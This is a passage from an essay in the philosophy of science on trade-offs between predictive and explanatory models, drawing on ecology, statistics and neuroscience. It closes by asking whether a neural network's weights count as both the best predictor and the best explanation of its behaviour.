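The first row of the table has the most severe kind of trade-off. Even so, someone who needs a predictive score of at least 0.6 and an explanatory score of at least 0.5 can use the (0.7, 0.6) model for both. If the requirement rises to 0.8 on each while the models and the trade-off between them stay the same, that model fails, and the person has to predict with the (0.9, 0.3) model and explain with the (0.4, 0.9) model.

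If one model predicts well enough for the users and another explains well enough, but no single model does both, there must be a Levins trade-off, because a model with the top score on both merits would have met both requirements. A Levins trade-off is therefore necessary for a real need for two models, but not sufficient. The need also depends on how much prediction and how much explanation the users require, which the literature on trade-offs seldom states.

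Parker, who gives the most careful account of what "good enough" means, defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if using it then achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a type of use, or context, if using it in that context is very likely to achieve the purpose. One of her examples is a model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level that come with hurricanes. Forecasters want to predict whether the surge at certain places on the coast will exceed set danger levels within 48 hours. A model that almost always gets this right is adequate for them, even if the water heights it predicts are inaccurate.

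Fitness, unlike adequacy, comes in degrees. Parker ranks the possible achievements of a purpose from the minimum acceptable to the most that anyone wants, and she calls a model fitter the higher the achievement for which it is adequate. The trade-off definitions concern which model ranks highest, whereas the need for a second model depends on whether the first reaches the minimum. Some purposes have only one level of achievement. Researchers who want to identify the source of a contaminant in a river either find it or don't, so every model that enables them to find it is equally fit. Predicting all of the addition network's answers is such a purpose if a single mistake counts as failure, which is why the rule, the weights and the cosines are equally fit for it.

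Parker also holds that an adequate model has to suit its target, user, method of use, circumstances and goal together. She gives the example of a mathematical model whose equations are very accurate but so complex that its users can't pick out the explanatory information. That model is inadequate for explaining the target *to them*. A model's explanatory score therefore depends on who is using it, and a trade-off between prediction and explanation may hold for one group of users but not another.

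Parker considers the objection that this blames the model for a failing of its users. She replies that the model is inadequate only in that context and would be adequate in many others. She also distinguishes adequacy in practice from adequacy in principle, which could mean adequacy for highly competent users with an ideal method in favourable circumstances. On her terms, Levins's third reason against the brute-force model, that its solutions would mean nothing to us, is a reason to think the model inadequate in practice. She expects this inadequacy to last, since people's cognitive limits may remain even when computing power does not hold scientists back. However, a limit can last a very long time without holding in principle.

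Haasnoot and colleagues (2014) used one model to meet several needs. They wanted to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of the century. The model's results for floods, droughts and the damage these cause had to be accurate enough for that purpose, but it didn't need to be the most accurate model of the delta. It also had to run fast enough to explore many policies within a five-year programme. They valued its transparency and adaptability because they meant to explore the options with the people affected. They tested it against more complex models and past records, checking, for example, whether it placed certain lakes correctly above or below the water level at which serious damage begins.

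This case is suggestive, but being transparent to stakeholders falls short of explaining a mechanism, and the evidence that the model was adequate is indirect. At most one of the climate scenarios the model covers will happen, so nobody can check most of its forecasts. Parker adds that Haasnoot and colleagues do not explain why passing their particular set of checks is enough to show that the model is adequate.

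Parker mentions that someone may want to predict correctly *for roughly the right reasons*, meaning that the prediction succeeds because the model accounts for the main factors that determine the outcome. Pairing an opaque forecaster with a separate explanatory model would not meet this goal, because the forecaster's success would not depend on the explanation. Someone with this goal needs one model that does both jobs well enough, even if it is not the best at either.

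### Limits of time and experiment

Practical limits also produce trade-offs. In *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, Collin Rice (2025) argues that philosophers have concentrated on how models represent their targets and neglected what modellers can measure and afford. According to Rice, modellers want to derive their parameters from available experiments, or at least compare them with the results, but this aim tends to conflict with their aim of building models that apply to many different systems.

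The tension arises partly because scientists do experiments on particular systems, so parameter values from one system may be wrong or meaningless in another. Experiments may also be too small or too short. Ecologists want to understand patterns over large areas and decades or centuries, but a ten-year study counts as long, and experiments usually cover a few square metres. Conversely, modellers often make a model widely applicable by leaving out the varied details of each system, which are the things an experimenter could have manipulated.

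Rice gives three cases. In 1994 Kenneth Wilson did eight sets of experiments on one population of a beetle that lays its eggs on seeds, measuring, for example, how competition between larvae affected their adult weight. He could then compare his measurements with rival models of how many eggs a female should lay, but the measurements are hard to extend to other species. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, went to the opposite extreme. He represented the fitness of a trait by its rate of increase in the population, which applies to any organism, but he admitted that we would always lack the information needed to calculate the genetic changes in an actual population.

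In the third case the two aims do not conflict. Some physicists model materials using quantities at a middle scale, such as correlations among groups of particles. These last long enough to measure with X-rays or neutrons, and they depend little on the finer details, so the same model fits many materials.

Because a model can improve on both aims at once in such cases, Rice classes his trade-off as simple attenuation and denies that it is a universal limit. But he also writes, more strongly, that a trade-off makes it "impossible (or difficult)" to maximise several aims in one model, which conflates a Levins trade-off with attenuation.

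The two are connected once there is a budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group could build the best possible predictor of some target in six months and the best possible explanation in another six, but that one model with both merits would take fifteen. If the group has a year, it cannot build the combined model, so there is a Levins trade-off among the models it can build. With fifteen months, it can build the combined model and the trade-off disappears, so the limit holds in practice but not in principle.

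On the same figures, two separate models take twelve months to build and the combined one takes fifteen, so scientists might sensibly build two even when one could do both jobs. The difference follows from the inequality for attenuation if a model with neither merit takes no time to build, because one model with both merits then takes longer than two models with one merit each. Attenuation can therefore be a reason to divide the work even if the claim is false. So the fact that scientists use one model to predict and another to explain, as Bokulich's geomorphologists do, is weak evidence that no single model could be best at both.

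Rice does not examine prediction and explanation as a pair, so whether they limit each other still has to be shown case by case. He does suggest that precise prediction probably trades off against time and computing resources, and he mentions that very complex and highly idealised models succeed at certain predictions in climate modelling. Modellers can also respond to a trade-off by comparing models of *different* phenomena. *Multiple-Models Juxtaposition and Trade-Offs among Modeling Desiderata* (2022) describes a case from developmental biology in which scientists display such models side by side. Some merits come from the individual models and others from the comparison, so the scientists can combine generality with detail.

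## Why accurate predictors can be poor explanations

An influential account of explanation leaves little room for prediction and explanation to conflict. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Suppose a water pipe bursts overnight. The explanation combines the law that water expands as it freezes with the strength of the pipe and the temperature that night. Anyone who had known all this the evening before could have used the same deduction to predict the burst. On this account, explanations and predictions have the same logical form and differ only in whether the person making the argument already knows that the event happened.

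In philosophy, the symmetry thesis implies that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel later granted that the second claim was open to question but continued to defend the first.

The barometer is the standard counterexample to the idea that whatever predicts an event also explains it. Storms regularly follow a sharp fall in a barometer's reading, so we can deduce from that regularity and today's reading that a storm is coming. The reading does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Forcing the needle down by hand would not bring a storm. The deduction has the form Hempel required of an explanation, but it leaves out the storm's cause, so it would also fail Craver and Kaplan's mapping requirement.

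Shmueli (2010) mentions in *To Explain or to Predict?* that navigators used Ptolemy's astronomy until recently, although its theory of the heavens was proven wrong long ago. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a similar modern case, in which a transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the movements of planets but did not uncover the laws behind them. Hempel could reject Ptolemy's theory as an explanation because he required the premises of an explanation to be true. The barometer is harder for him to reject because the regularity it relies on is real.

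Evolutionary theory is the usual counterexample to the claim that whatever we can explain, we could have predicted. Suppose a flood drowns most of the animals in a valley, and the survivors belong to species that can swim. A biologist can explain afterwards why those species survived, but could not have predicted it without knowing that a flood was coming. Hempel can fairly reply that he claims only that someone who had the explanation's premises in time could have made the prediction. This reply is weaker where chance matters a great deal, as it does in which mutations arise, because the outcome may be improbable even given all the earlier facts.

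The flood example does show that forecasters often lack information that explainers have. Shmueli gives everyday examples. The barrels in which a wine aged help explain its quality, but nobody can use them to forecast it while the grapes are still on the vine. Today's oil price may help explain today's airfares, but a forecast of next month's fares would need next month's oil price.

### How a false model can predict better than the true one

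Shmueli's main argument is statistical and does not depend on when information arrives. Suppose that an outcome $Y$ depends on some measured inputs $x$ through a true function $f$, plus random noise, and that a researcher uses a sample of data to fit a model $\hat f$. The expected squared error of the model's prediction for a new case is then

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat f(x)).$$

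The term $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ is the noise, which would remain even if the researcher knew $f$ exactly. The middle term is squared bias, the error from giving the model the wrong form. The last term is estimation variance, which arises because a different sample would have produced different coefficients and therefore different predictions.

Researchers who want to test a causal theory try to minimise bias, so that their equation represents the theory accurately. Forecasters care only about the total prediction error, so they will accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more.

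A small example shows how this can favour a false model. Let the true process be

$$y = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1. One researcher knows the correct form and estimates both coefficients from 20 observations. Another leaves out $x_2$ and estimates only the coefficient of $x_1$.

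Leaving out $x_2$ adds a squared bias of $0.1^2 \times 1 = 0.01$, the average square of the missing term $0.1x_2$. Including $x_2$ adds variance instead, because the researcher has to estimate its coefficient from noisy data. That variance is about $1/n$ for $n$ observations, or 0.05 when $n$ is 20. The false model therefore avoids 0.05 of error and adds 0.01. Estimating the coefficient of $x_1$ adds about 0.05 to the error of both models, so the total errors are about 1.10 for the correct form and 1.06 for the false one.

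| Observations | Correct form, both coefficients estimated | $x_2$ left out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.100 | 1.060 |
| 50 | 1.040 | 1.030 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.011 |
| unlimited | 1.000 | 1.010 |

These figures are approximate, and the exact errors are slightly higher in small samples. The false model's advantage ends near 100 observations, where $1/n$ falls to 0.01.

Shmueli cites a general result by Wu, Harris and McAuley, which says that leaving out $q$ predictors improves prediction when

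$$q\sigma^2 > \beta_2' X_2'(I-H_1)X_2\beta_2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The right-hand side measures how much the omitted terms contribute, over the whole sample, beyond what the remaining predictors can reproduce. In the example, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is about $0.01n$, which again gives a limit of 100 observations.

The false model would predict better up to about 400 observations if the noise had a standard deviation of 2. It would predict better up to about 530 if the two predictors had a correlation of 0.9, because $x_1$ would then stand in for much of $x_2$ and it would be hard to separate their effects from the data.

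The false model's advantage disappears without noise or with unlimited data. Without noise, two observations would normally be enough to recover both coefficients exactly, so the correct form would make no errors, while the false one would still lack the $x_2$ term. With unlimited data, the variance disappears, but the false model's squared bias of 0.01 remains. Shmueli quotes the statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa as saying that finding the true structure and predicting well may not differ significantly under either condition.

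The false model beats only an equation that has the correct form but badly estimated coefficients. With the true coefficients, 1 and 0.1, that equation has an expected error of 1.00, the lowest any model can achieve. With 20 observations, the estimate of the second coefficient has a standard error of about 0.22, so it would be negative about one time in three. A researcher who got a negative estimate would think that $x_2$ lowers $y$ when it actually raises it, so this model would also explain the role of $x_2$ poorly, despite its correct form.

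Still, the example shows how dynamical and representational fidelity can conflict. A full copy of the target would avoid the conflict, but 20 noisy observations aren't enough to build one. Of the models the two researchers can fit, the one with the more accurate structure has less accurate outputs. This limit is practical, since it depends on the amount and quality of the data. It should matter much less for an AI network, which researchers can run without noise as often as they like.

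### Useful predictors that are not causes

Shmueli points out that a forecaster can use any variable associated with the outcome, whereas someone who wants a causal explanation has to ask why the association exists. This difference would remain even with more data.

Online auctions show the difference between explaining and predicting. Lucking-Reiley and colleagues used 461 eBay coin auctions to study how the coin's book value, the minimum bid, the length of the auction and the seller's ratings affect the final price. They left out the number of bids, although it probably affects the price, because it results from the bidders' own choices and would have distorted their estimates of the other effects. But someone forecasting the price of an auction in progress would want to use the number of bids so far, and the history of that number is even more useful.

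The Netflix Prize went further towards pure prediction. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a system that predicted users' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own. A team from AT&T, some of whose members were in the winning group in 2009, found that knowing which films a user had chosen to rate improved predictions, whatever the ratings were. Information about actors and directors did not improve their best models, although the team thought it could explain some of the users' behaviour. They also found it easier to gain accuracy by blending several simple models than by making one model more complex, but a reader can learn little from such a blend about why anyone likes a film.

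These cases show that forecasters have good reasons to use variables and methods that make a poor causal account, but not that a complete causal account would predict worse. If a forecaster knew what every bidder was willing to pay, the number of bids might add little to the forecast.

Researchers can also mistake explanatory success for predictive success. They often treat a model's fit to the data used to build it as a measure of how well it will predict new cases. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 articles in two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of them included proper predictive modelling or testing.

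Shmueli treats predictive accuracy and explanatory power as separate dimensions of a model, and recommends that researchers report both. She also thinks a good predictor can show how much an explanation is missing. If an explanatory model predicts far worse than the best forecasting model, the data probably contain patterns that the theory has not captured, whereas if it predicts nearly as well, there may be little left to find. Researchers can therefore use a predictor to judge an explanation even when the predictor is too opaque to provide one.

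### Chirimuuta's case from neuroscience

In Shmueli's regression, a model that is too simple predicts best because data are scarce. The philosopher Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, describes the opposite situation, in which neuroscientists have plenty of data and their best predictors are very complex. She thinks simpler, less accurate models give them more understanding. In her cases, the model is an artificial neural network and the target is a group of neurons in a brain.

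The models she discusses describe what neurons compute. Some predict how a neuron responds to an image or an intended movement. Others, called decoders, infer the intended movement from the neurons' activity, for example to steer a robotic arm. Researchers use neural networks in these cases because they can approximate almost any mathematical relation between two sets of data. The networks are not meant to copy the brain's wiring.

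Chirimuuta judges the models by a standard of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without exact calculation. An oracle that always gave correct predictions would not meet this standard, because its users could not understand how it produced them.

Her first case is the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. In 1986 Georgopoulos and colleagues published a decoder called the population vector algorithm. It assumes that each neuron fires most strongly for movement in one preferred direction, and that its firing falls with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the movement. The decoder adds up the preferred directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron is firing. In an invented example, a neuron preferring "down" fires at strength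 10 and one preferring "left" fires at strength 3. The predicted movement is then downwards and about 17 degrees to the left, and a reader can see the rough direction without calculating it.

The algorithm falsely assumes that typical neurons in this area follow the cosine rule and that their preferred directions are evenly spread. Researchers nevertheless used linear models of this kind for nearly three decades. In 2006 Wu and colleagues introduced decoders with a Kalman filter, which keep a linear relation but combine each new reading with a continually updated prediction of the movement's path. This smooths out noise that would otherwise make the arm or cursor jitter.

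The neuroscientist Krishna Shenoy's group then trained a recurrent neural network, which has feedback loops, to do the decoding. Users reached their targets faster with it than with a Kalman filter. In a later comparison with the best filter of the time, the network was also more accurate and less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons. But the network has no built-in explicit assumption about what the neurons represent, and its builders could not say in words how the neurons' firing relates to the speed of an intended movement.

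Models of the visual system have changed in a similar way. Early models of cells in the retina and the primary visual cortex assumed that a cell adds up the light in the areas that excite it, subtracts the light in those that inhibit it, and converts the result into a firing rate. They predicted responses to dots and bars of light fairly well but failed on natural images. Later models that added simple formulas for how cells affect each other also did poorly on natural images. McIntosh and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network, a type widely used to recognise objects in images, on retinal cells' responses to 25 minutes of moving images. The network predicted responses to new images, and it predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well even when trained only on flickering visual noise. Cadena and colleagues (2019) found that such networks also outperformed the best earlier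 models of the primary visual cortex.

Chirimuuta ranks these models by accuracy but gives no scores, so her cases do not show how large the improvements are. The ranking is enough to show a Levins trade-off, provided she is also right about which models give more understanding.

Chirimuuta supports that ranking with four features that the older models have and the networks lack. Researchers can draw the older models as circuit diagrams, which suggest how real neurons might be connected. The models' assumptions about what neurons represent are explicit. The models are basically linear, so it is easy to see how a change in the input affects the output. Their mathematical functions are also written out, whereas a trained network's function is hidden in its connections. Chirimuuta argues that the networks predict well because they closely approximate a very complicated function, and that they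 lack these features for the same reason. She concludes that these models are either very intelligible or accurate, but not both.

Chirimuuta argues that the networks do not provide understanding because they do not show why the neurons compute one function rather than another. For the early visual models, researchers could argue that the function was an efficient way to process visual information, but they cannot argue this about a function they have not identified. The networks do very well by Hempel's standards, since they show what responses to expect, and a follower of Hempel might say that they had solved the problem of what these neurons encode. Some neuroscientists have suggested redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control, but Chirimuuta rejects this. The Transmitter's *Trading places* likewise argues that neuroscience would lose important insights if prediction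 completely replaced explanation.

Chirimuuta argues that a false model can give more understanding than a more accurate one, because people need models that simplify and distort a complicated system until they can follow it. Shmueli would rank the same models differently, because for her a model explains well if it represents the causal theory accurately. More data weakens Shmueli's argument but may strengthen Chirimuuta's, because large datasets allow complex networks to predict more accurately than simpler models.

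Chirimuuta expects the trade-off mainly where simple functions approximate a system poorly and scientists want to predict its behaviour outside the laboratory. She says it does not hold throughout science, but she expects it to be permanent in her two cases. She argues that even if researchers could write out a trained network's function, it would be nonlinear and have many more terms than the older equations, so looking at it would not give them the same sense of how the system behaves.

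### Crook and Kästner's reply

The philosophers Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that neuroscience faces a fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. They accept that more predictive models may be harder to understand, but they reject the premise that a model's ease of understanding shows how much it can help scientists understand the brain. A difficult model, they argue, may teach scientists more about the brain than an easy one, once they have interpreted it.

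Crook and Kästner describe a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob has a model that adds two variables, which may not correspond to any of the factors. He understands his model perfectly, but it predicts badly. Alice has a model that approximates all five factors. She ignores one of them, sometimes mixes up the multipliers and makes mistakes in mental arithmetic, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the system better than Bob does, although she understands her own model less well than he understands his.

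The example shows that understanding a model differs from understanding its target, but it is a weak reply to Chirimuuta. It judges Alice's understanding by her predictions, when the dispute is about whether prediction and understanding can exist without each other. The parts of Alice's model also correspond to factors in the system, an advantage that users of a neural decoder lack. If she had only a sealed device that gave the same answers, it would be much less obvious that she understood the system better than Bob.

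A study of working memory supports their position better. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory during a delay, some with short-term changes in the strength of their connections and some without. Both kinds held the items despite distractions, but the performance of those with changing connections declined more gradually when they lost connections, and their activity was closer to that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The comparison gave the researchers evidence about what these changes might do in a brain without their having to write out what each trained network computes.

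Crook and Kästner are right that neuroscientists can learn about the brain from a model that is hard to understand. But the working-memory networks were built to test a hypothesis about a biological mechanism, whereas Chirimuuta's argument is about networks used only to fit a function. Crook and Kästner answer a broader argument than the one she makes, so her ranking of the decoders and visual models could still be correct.

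Crook and Kästner's proposal is also compatible with the claim that the best predictor is not the best explanation. They think scientists understand the brain by combining many models with diagrams, experimental results and written accounts, and that pooling these sources lets a science avoid trade-offs within individual models. Neuroscience as a whole can then gain in both prediction and understanding, but it does so by using several models, as Bokulich's division of labour recommends. Chirimuuta has the stronger argument about individual models, since Crook and Kästner allow that her trade-off may exist there, but they have the stronger argument about whether neural networks will hold back the understanding of the brain.

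Crook and Kästner also give a reason to doubt that the trade-off in Chirimuuta's cases is permanent. Chirimuuta assumes that the function inside a trained network would still be complicated after researchers had recovered it. Crook and Kästner describe a study by Cammarata and colleagues of the parts of InceptionV1, an image-classification network, that detect curves. These parts have more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers found that they carry out an algorithm that takes only a few sentences to describe. The researchers understood it well enough to rebuild that part of the network from scratch.

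This is one function in a network that was not built as a model of the brain, so it does not show that the decoders contain anything as simple. Some of the network's units resemble real neurons. Willeke and colleagues found groups of cells in the visual cortex of macaques that respond to features such as curves, fur patterns and eye-like shapes, and noted a striking similarity to units in InceptionV1. They suggested using such networks to form hypotheses about the cells and testing them in animals. But Crook and Kästner also report that networks trained on images tend to favour texture over shape, while people do the opposite, so researchers have to check which features of a network are shared by the brain.

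Even when interpretation succeeds, the short description it produces is a different model from the network. As with the addition network, anyone who wants exact outputs still has to run the original. Crook and Kästner use Lawler and Sullivan's distinction between explanations that a model contains and explanations that researchers reach with a model's help. They consider the usefulness of interpreting networks this way the most uncertain part of their proposal.

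## How AI systems differ from ecological and physical targets

Researchers can copy a trained network and measure it completely, but they can do neither with the animal populations, rivers and brains that Levins, Bokulich and Chirimuuta used as cases. Networks also differ from most natural targets in how much one specimen varies from the next, and that variation affects how severe a trade-off is.

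### Variation among targets

Matthewson and Weisberg contrast cane toads with electrons. Cane toad populations grow at different rates on different continents, whereas all electrons have the same mass and charge. Suppose, with invented figures, that toads multiply at a rate $r$ of 0.3 on one continent and 0.6 on another. A model that puts $r$ between 0.2 and 0.7 fits both populations, but one that puts it between 0.55 and 0.65 fits only the second. The biologist gains precision but loses generality. A physicist who adds another correct digit to the electron's mass still has a model that fits every electron. Matthewson and Weisberg's proof about possible targets applies to both cases, since we can imagine electrons with other masses, but only the biologist loses actual targets.

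In a 2011 paper, Matthewson argued more generally that trade-offs depend on the systems a science studies. Elliott-Graves discusses Matthewson's example of the Airbus A380 in *Generality and Causal Interdependence in Ecology*. The aircraft is very complex, but each one is much like the next, so engineers can build a model that is precise, realistic and true of the whole fleet. A forest and a marine ecosystem may both have plants, herbivores and predators, but the organisms at each level differ so much that a detailed description of one ecosystem won't fit the other. A model of a complex target can therefore avoid the trade-off if there are many other targets just like it.

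In his doctoral dissertation, *Generality and the limits of model-based science*, Matthewson defends a second trade-off, between generality and causal detail. It arises when different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model of timekeeping that includes a pendulum does not cover quartz watches. Matthewson concludes that scientists need several modelling approaches to explain varied targets as well as possible. He presents this as a limit in principle rather than a result of poor instruments or slow computers.

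Elliott-Graves agrees that variation matters, but thinks Matthewson focuses too much on whether the parts of two systems are different kinds of thing. She is more interested in whether the parts have different effects, which she calls causal heterogeneity. Sardines and anchovies are different fish that play a very similar role in marine food chains. Conversely, the same species of plants and soil microbes live together in different prairies, but their interactions help the plants in some places and harm them in others.

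Her example of St John's wort shows how easily ecologists can miss a difference in causes. Bees pollinate the plant and dragonflies eat the bees. Knight and colleagues found in 2005 that the amount of St John's wort depended on whether nearby ponds contained fish. Fish eat dragonfly larvae, so fish in a pond lead to fewer dragonflies, more bees and more St John's wort. Ecologists who studied only what happened on land could see that some places had fewer dragonflies but not why.

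Elliott-Graves thinks causal heterogeneity mainly sharpens the trade-off between generality and realism. A general model of how an A380 flies has to include wind, speed and weight, but it can leave out the logo on the tail. Ecosystems more often differ in ways that affect how they behave, as planes with different engines do, so a model that keeps only what all ecosystems share leaves out real causes. For instance, standard models of how forests respond to drought concentrate on leaves and stems, because interactions below ground vary too much for most models to include in detail. According to Phillips and colleagues, this omission has made both the explanations and the predictions less accurate. They recommend flexible models that include whichever below-ground factors matter in each forest.

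Causes can also change within one ecosystem, which makes forecasting difficult. Soil microbes often harm an exotic plant when it first arrives and later begin to help it. Elliott-Graves's *Ecological Complexity* describes two islands off South Africa, four kilometres apart. Lobsters lived around both until the early 1970s, but later only around one, while mussels and whelks covered the seabed around the other. When scientists put about 1,000 lobsters back there, the whelks, which lobsters normally eat, ate them all within 45 minutes. In a survey by Doak and colleagues, 98% of established field ecologists reported surprises like this one. Such surprises are therefore widespread, but the survey doesn't measure how often ecologists' predictions fail, because one surprise in a long career would be enough for a yes.

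Gelfert (2013) argues in *Strategies of model-building in condensed matter physics* that physicists can study varied things too, though the arguments above might suggest that only biologists do. Condensed-matter physicists, who study solids and liquids, can now measure, model and manipulate features specific to one sample. For example, two tiny wires of the same metal can conduct electricity differently because their impurities lie in different places. Gelfert concludes that modelling in parts of physics has become more like modelling in biology. If he is right, targets that didn't evolve can also show the variation that produces trade-offs. How much variation there is also depends on the question, since a physicist who wants the average conductivity of a thick cable can ignore where each impurity lies.

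Variation among targets doesn't by itself make the best predictor differ from the best explanation. In the drought example, leaving out the roots made both prediction and explanation worse, and putting them back should improve both. The best predictor and the best explanation differ only if generality is part of what makes an explanation good. Matthewson argues that a certain kind of generality does improve explanations. On that view, the best explanation of a pattern found in many ecosystems is a general model, while the best predictor of one forest is a detailed local model. When targets are uniform, a detailed model of one also fits the others, so this reason for having two models no longer applies.

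### What varies in AI

All copies of a trained network have the same weights, so they are more alike than two airliners. The full list of weights therefore describes every copy. Networks are like electrons in this respect, since a modeller can add any amount of correct detail and still describe them all.

Copies can still give different answers to the same question, for two reasons. First, a language network computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and software then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Second, computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. These differences are tiny, but they can change which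 token is picked when two are almost tied, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Engineers can remove both sources of variation by fixing the random numbers and the order of the operations.

There is much more variation between networks that are not copies of each other. Training usually starts from random weights, so a second network trained to add modulo 113 may rely on frequencies other than 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Models of such networks show Matthewson's trade-off between generality and causal detail. The list of weights fits only copies of one network. An account that specifies the five frequencies would also fit any other network that used them in the same way. The claim that the network uses a few frequencies fits more networks but describes each one less fully. The rule "add modulo 113" fits every network that has learned the task, whatever its mechanism, but contains no causal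 detail.

A network's behaviour also depends on the text it receives, which may include the developer's instructions, earlier conversation and documents. The same weights can produce helpful advice after one prompt and nonsense after another, much as the same plants and microbes interact differently in different prairies. But a researcher can save the whole prompt and reuse it, whereas no ecologist has a complete record of a prairie's history. If the network can search the web or run programs, the results become part of its input, and they may differ from one day to the next.

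Whether AI systems resemble electrons or ecosystems therefore depends on what counts as the target. The table separates copies of one network from the products companies build around networks.

| | Ecosystems | Electrons | Copies of one network | AI products in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between targets | large, often in the causes | none | none | large, in version, prompts, tools and other agents |
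| Change over time | yes, even with the same species | none | none while the weights stay fixed | yes, with each update and each new input |
| What researchers know | a small share of the parts | mass and charge, very accurately | every weight | every weight if they have the file, but little about future users |
| Restarting from the same state | hardly ever possible | possible, though results can vary by chance | possible | possible only with a record of everything the product received |

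### Levins's reasons applied to a network

Levins's first two reasons against the brute-force model were that nobody could measure its parameters or solve its equations. Neither applies to a network whose weights researchers have, because they can read the weights from a file and do the calculation by running the network. Shmueli's concern about estimation variance doesn't apply either, since researchers don't have to estimate the weights from noisy data. Levins also thought that each extra parameter could make a large model more sensitive to errors, but an exact copy of the network has no errors in its parameters.

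Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers who study neural networks to a biologist who knew every reaction in every cell of the body. These researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part at any point in the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science because a network is a mathematical object, yet researchers study it by experiment, as naturalists study animals. Physicists look for mathematics that describes what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers start with the complete mathematics and still have to find out what it does.

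Levins's third reason, that the solution would have no meaning for us, still applies to AI systems. A language network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token it processes. With 100 billion weights, that is about 200 billion steps per token. Someone who checked one step per second would need more than 6,000 years to follow the computation for a single token, and would still not know why the network produced it.

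Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this gap using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any machine that processes information. The computational level describes the machine's goal and why that goal is appropriate. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level describes how physical parts carry out that procedure. For the addition network, the rule belongs to the computational level, the account in sines and cosines to the algorithmic level, and the weights to the implementation level. Large networks remain poorly understood at the computational and algorithmic levels because researchers have to discover the relevant variables, which are usually not single weights or neurons.

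### Are the weights the single model?

If the weights reproduce a network's behaviour exactly and leave out no part of it, they are an obvious candidate for a single model that is best at both prediction and explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer a way to judge this candidate by listing explanatory virtues, the merits that scientists should look for in an explanation. They call an implementation-level account the straightforward explanation. For a given input, this is the full trace of the computation, with every weight, operation and intermediate result.

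This explanation does very well on several of their criteria. They define accuracy as the probability that an explanation assigns to the observed data, and the trace assigns the maximum probability, 1, to the scores the network computes. The trace contains no contradictions and describes every causal step from input to output. It is also falsifiable, because one wrong number would refute it.

The addition network's list of weights does much worse on simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi count among the most important merits. They consider three measures: the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The list does badly on the second measure because it is even longer than a plain table of the answers.

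For a language network, however, a table would be far longer than the weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are exactly ten tokens long is

$$100{,}000^{10} = 10^{50}.$$

No table could hold the answers to every possible prompt, but 100 billion weights are enough to compute them all. The weights are therefore an extreme compression of the behaviour they produce. If understanding were only a matter of compression, they would count as a good explanation of that behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject this conclusion, pointing out that a zip file need not give anyone more understanding than the original file. They hold that an explanation has to compress the data in a way that helps people understand it. By that standard, the weights fail as an explanation because people can't follow them, despite their compactness.

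Another merit comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever turns up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a score,

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the accuracy of explanation $E$ and $k(E)$ is a measure of its complexity, such as its length. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Suppose the data are the addition network's answers. Rounding off the last digit of one weight would almost certainly leave every answer the same and make the list slightly shorter, so the score would rise. By this test, the list of weights is easy to vary. If the data are the exact scores behind the answers, the same rounding would usually make the explanation wrong, and the list might pass. The verdict depends on what counts as the network's behaviour,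 as it did when the question was which model predicts best.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that connect many observations. They measure how well an explanation $E$ does this for the observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \times \dots \times P(x_n \mid E)}.$$

An explanation gets a high score if it makes the observations much more probable together than one would expect from their separate probabilities. The weights give every observation a probability of 1, both separately and together, so their score is $\log 1 = 0$. The rule and the cosines also score 0 on the network's answers, because they too give every answer a probability of 1. The formula therefore can't rank explanations that predict perfectly, and the case against the weights has to rest on the idea behind the formula, that a good explanation connects observations.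 Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of induction heads, which are parts that a language network reuses for many tasks. An explanation that identified such a part would connect those tasks. A trace contains the same operations but doesn't mark them as one part doing one job.

The weights also contain no general laws. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" applies even to untested gases, but a list of one network's weights applies only to that network and its copies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar complaint about some interpretability research, asking whether cataloguing every feature in a network differs much from naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

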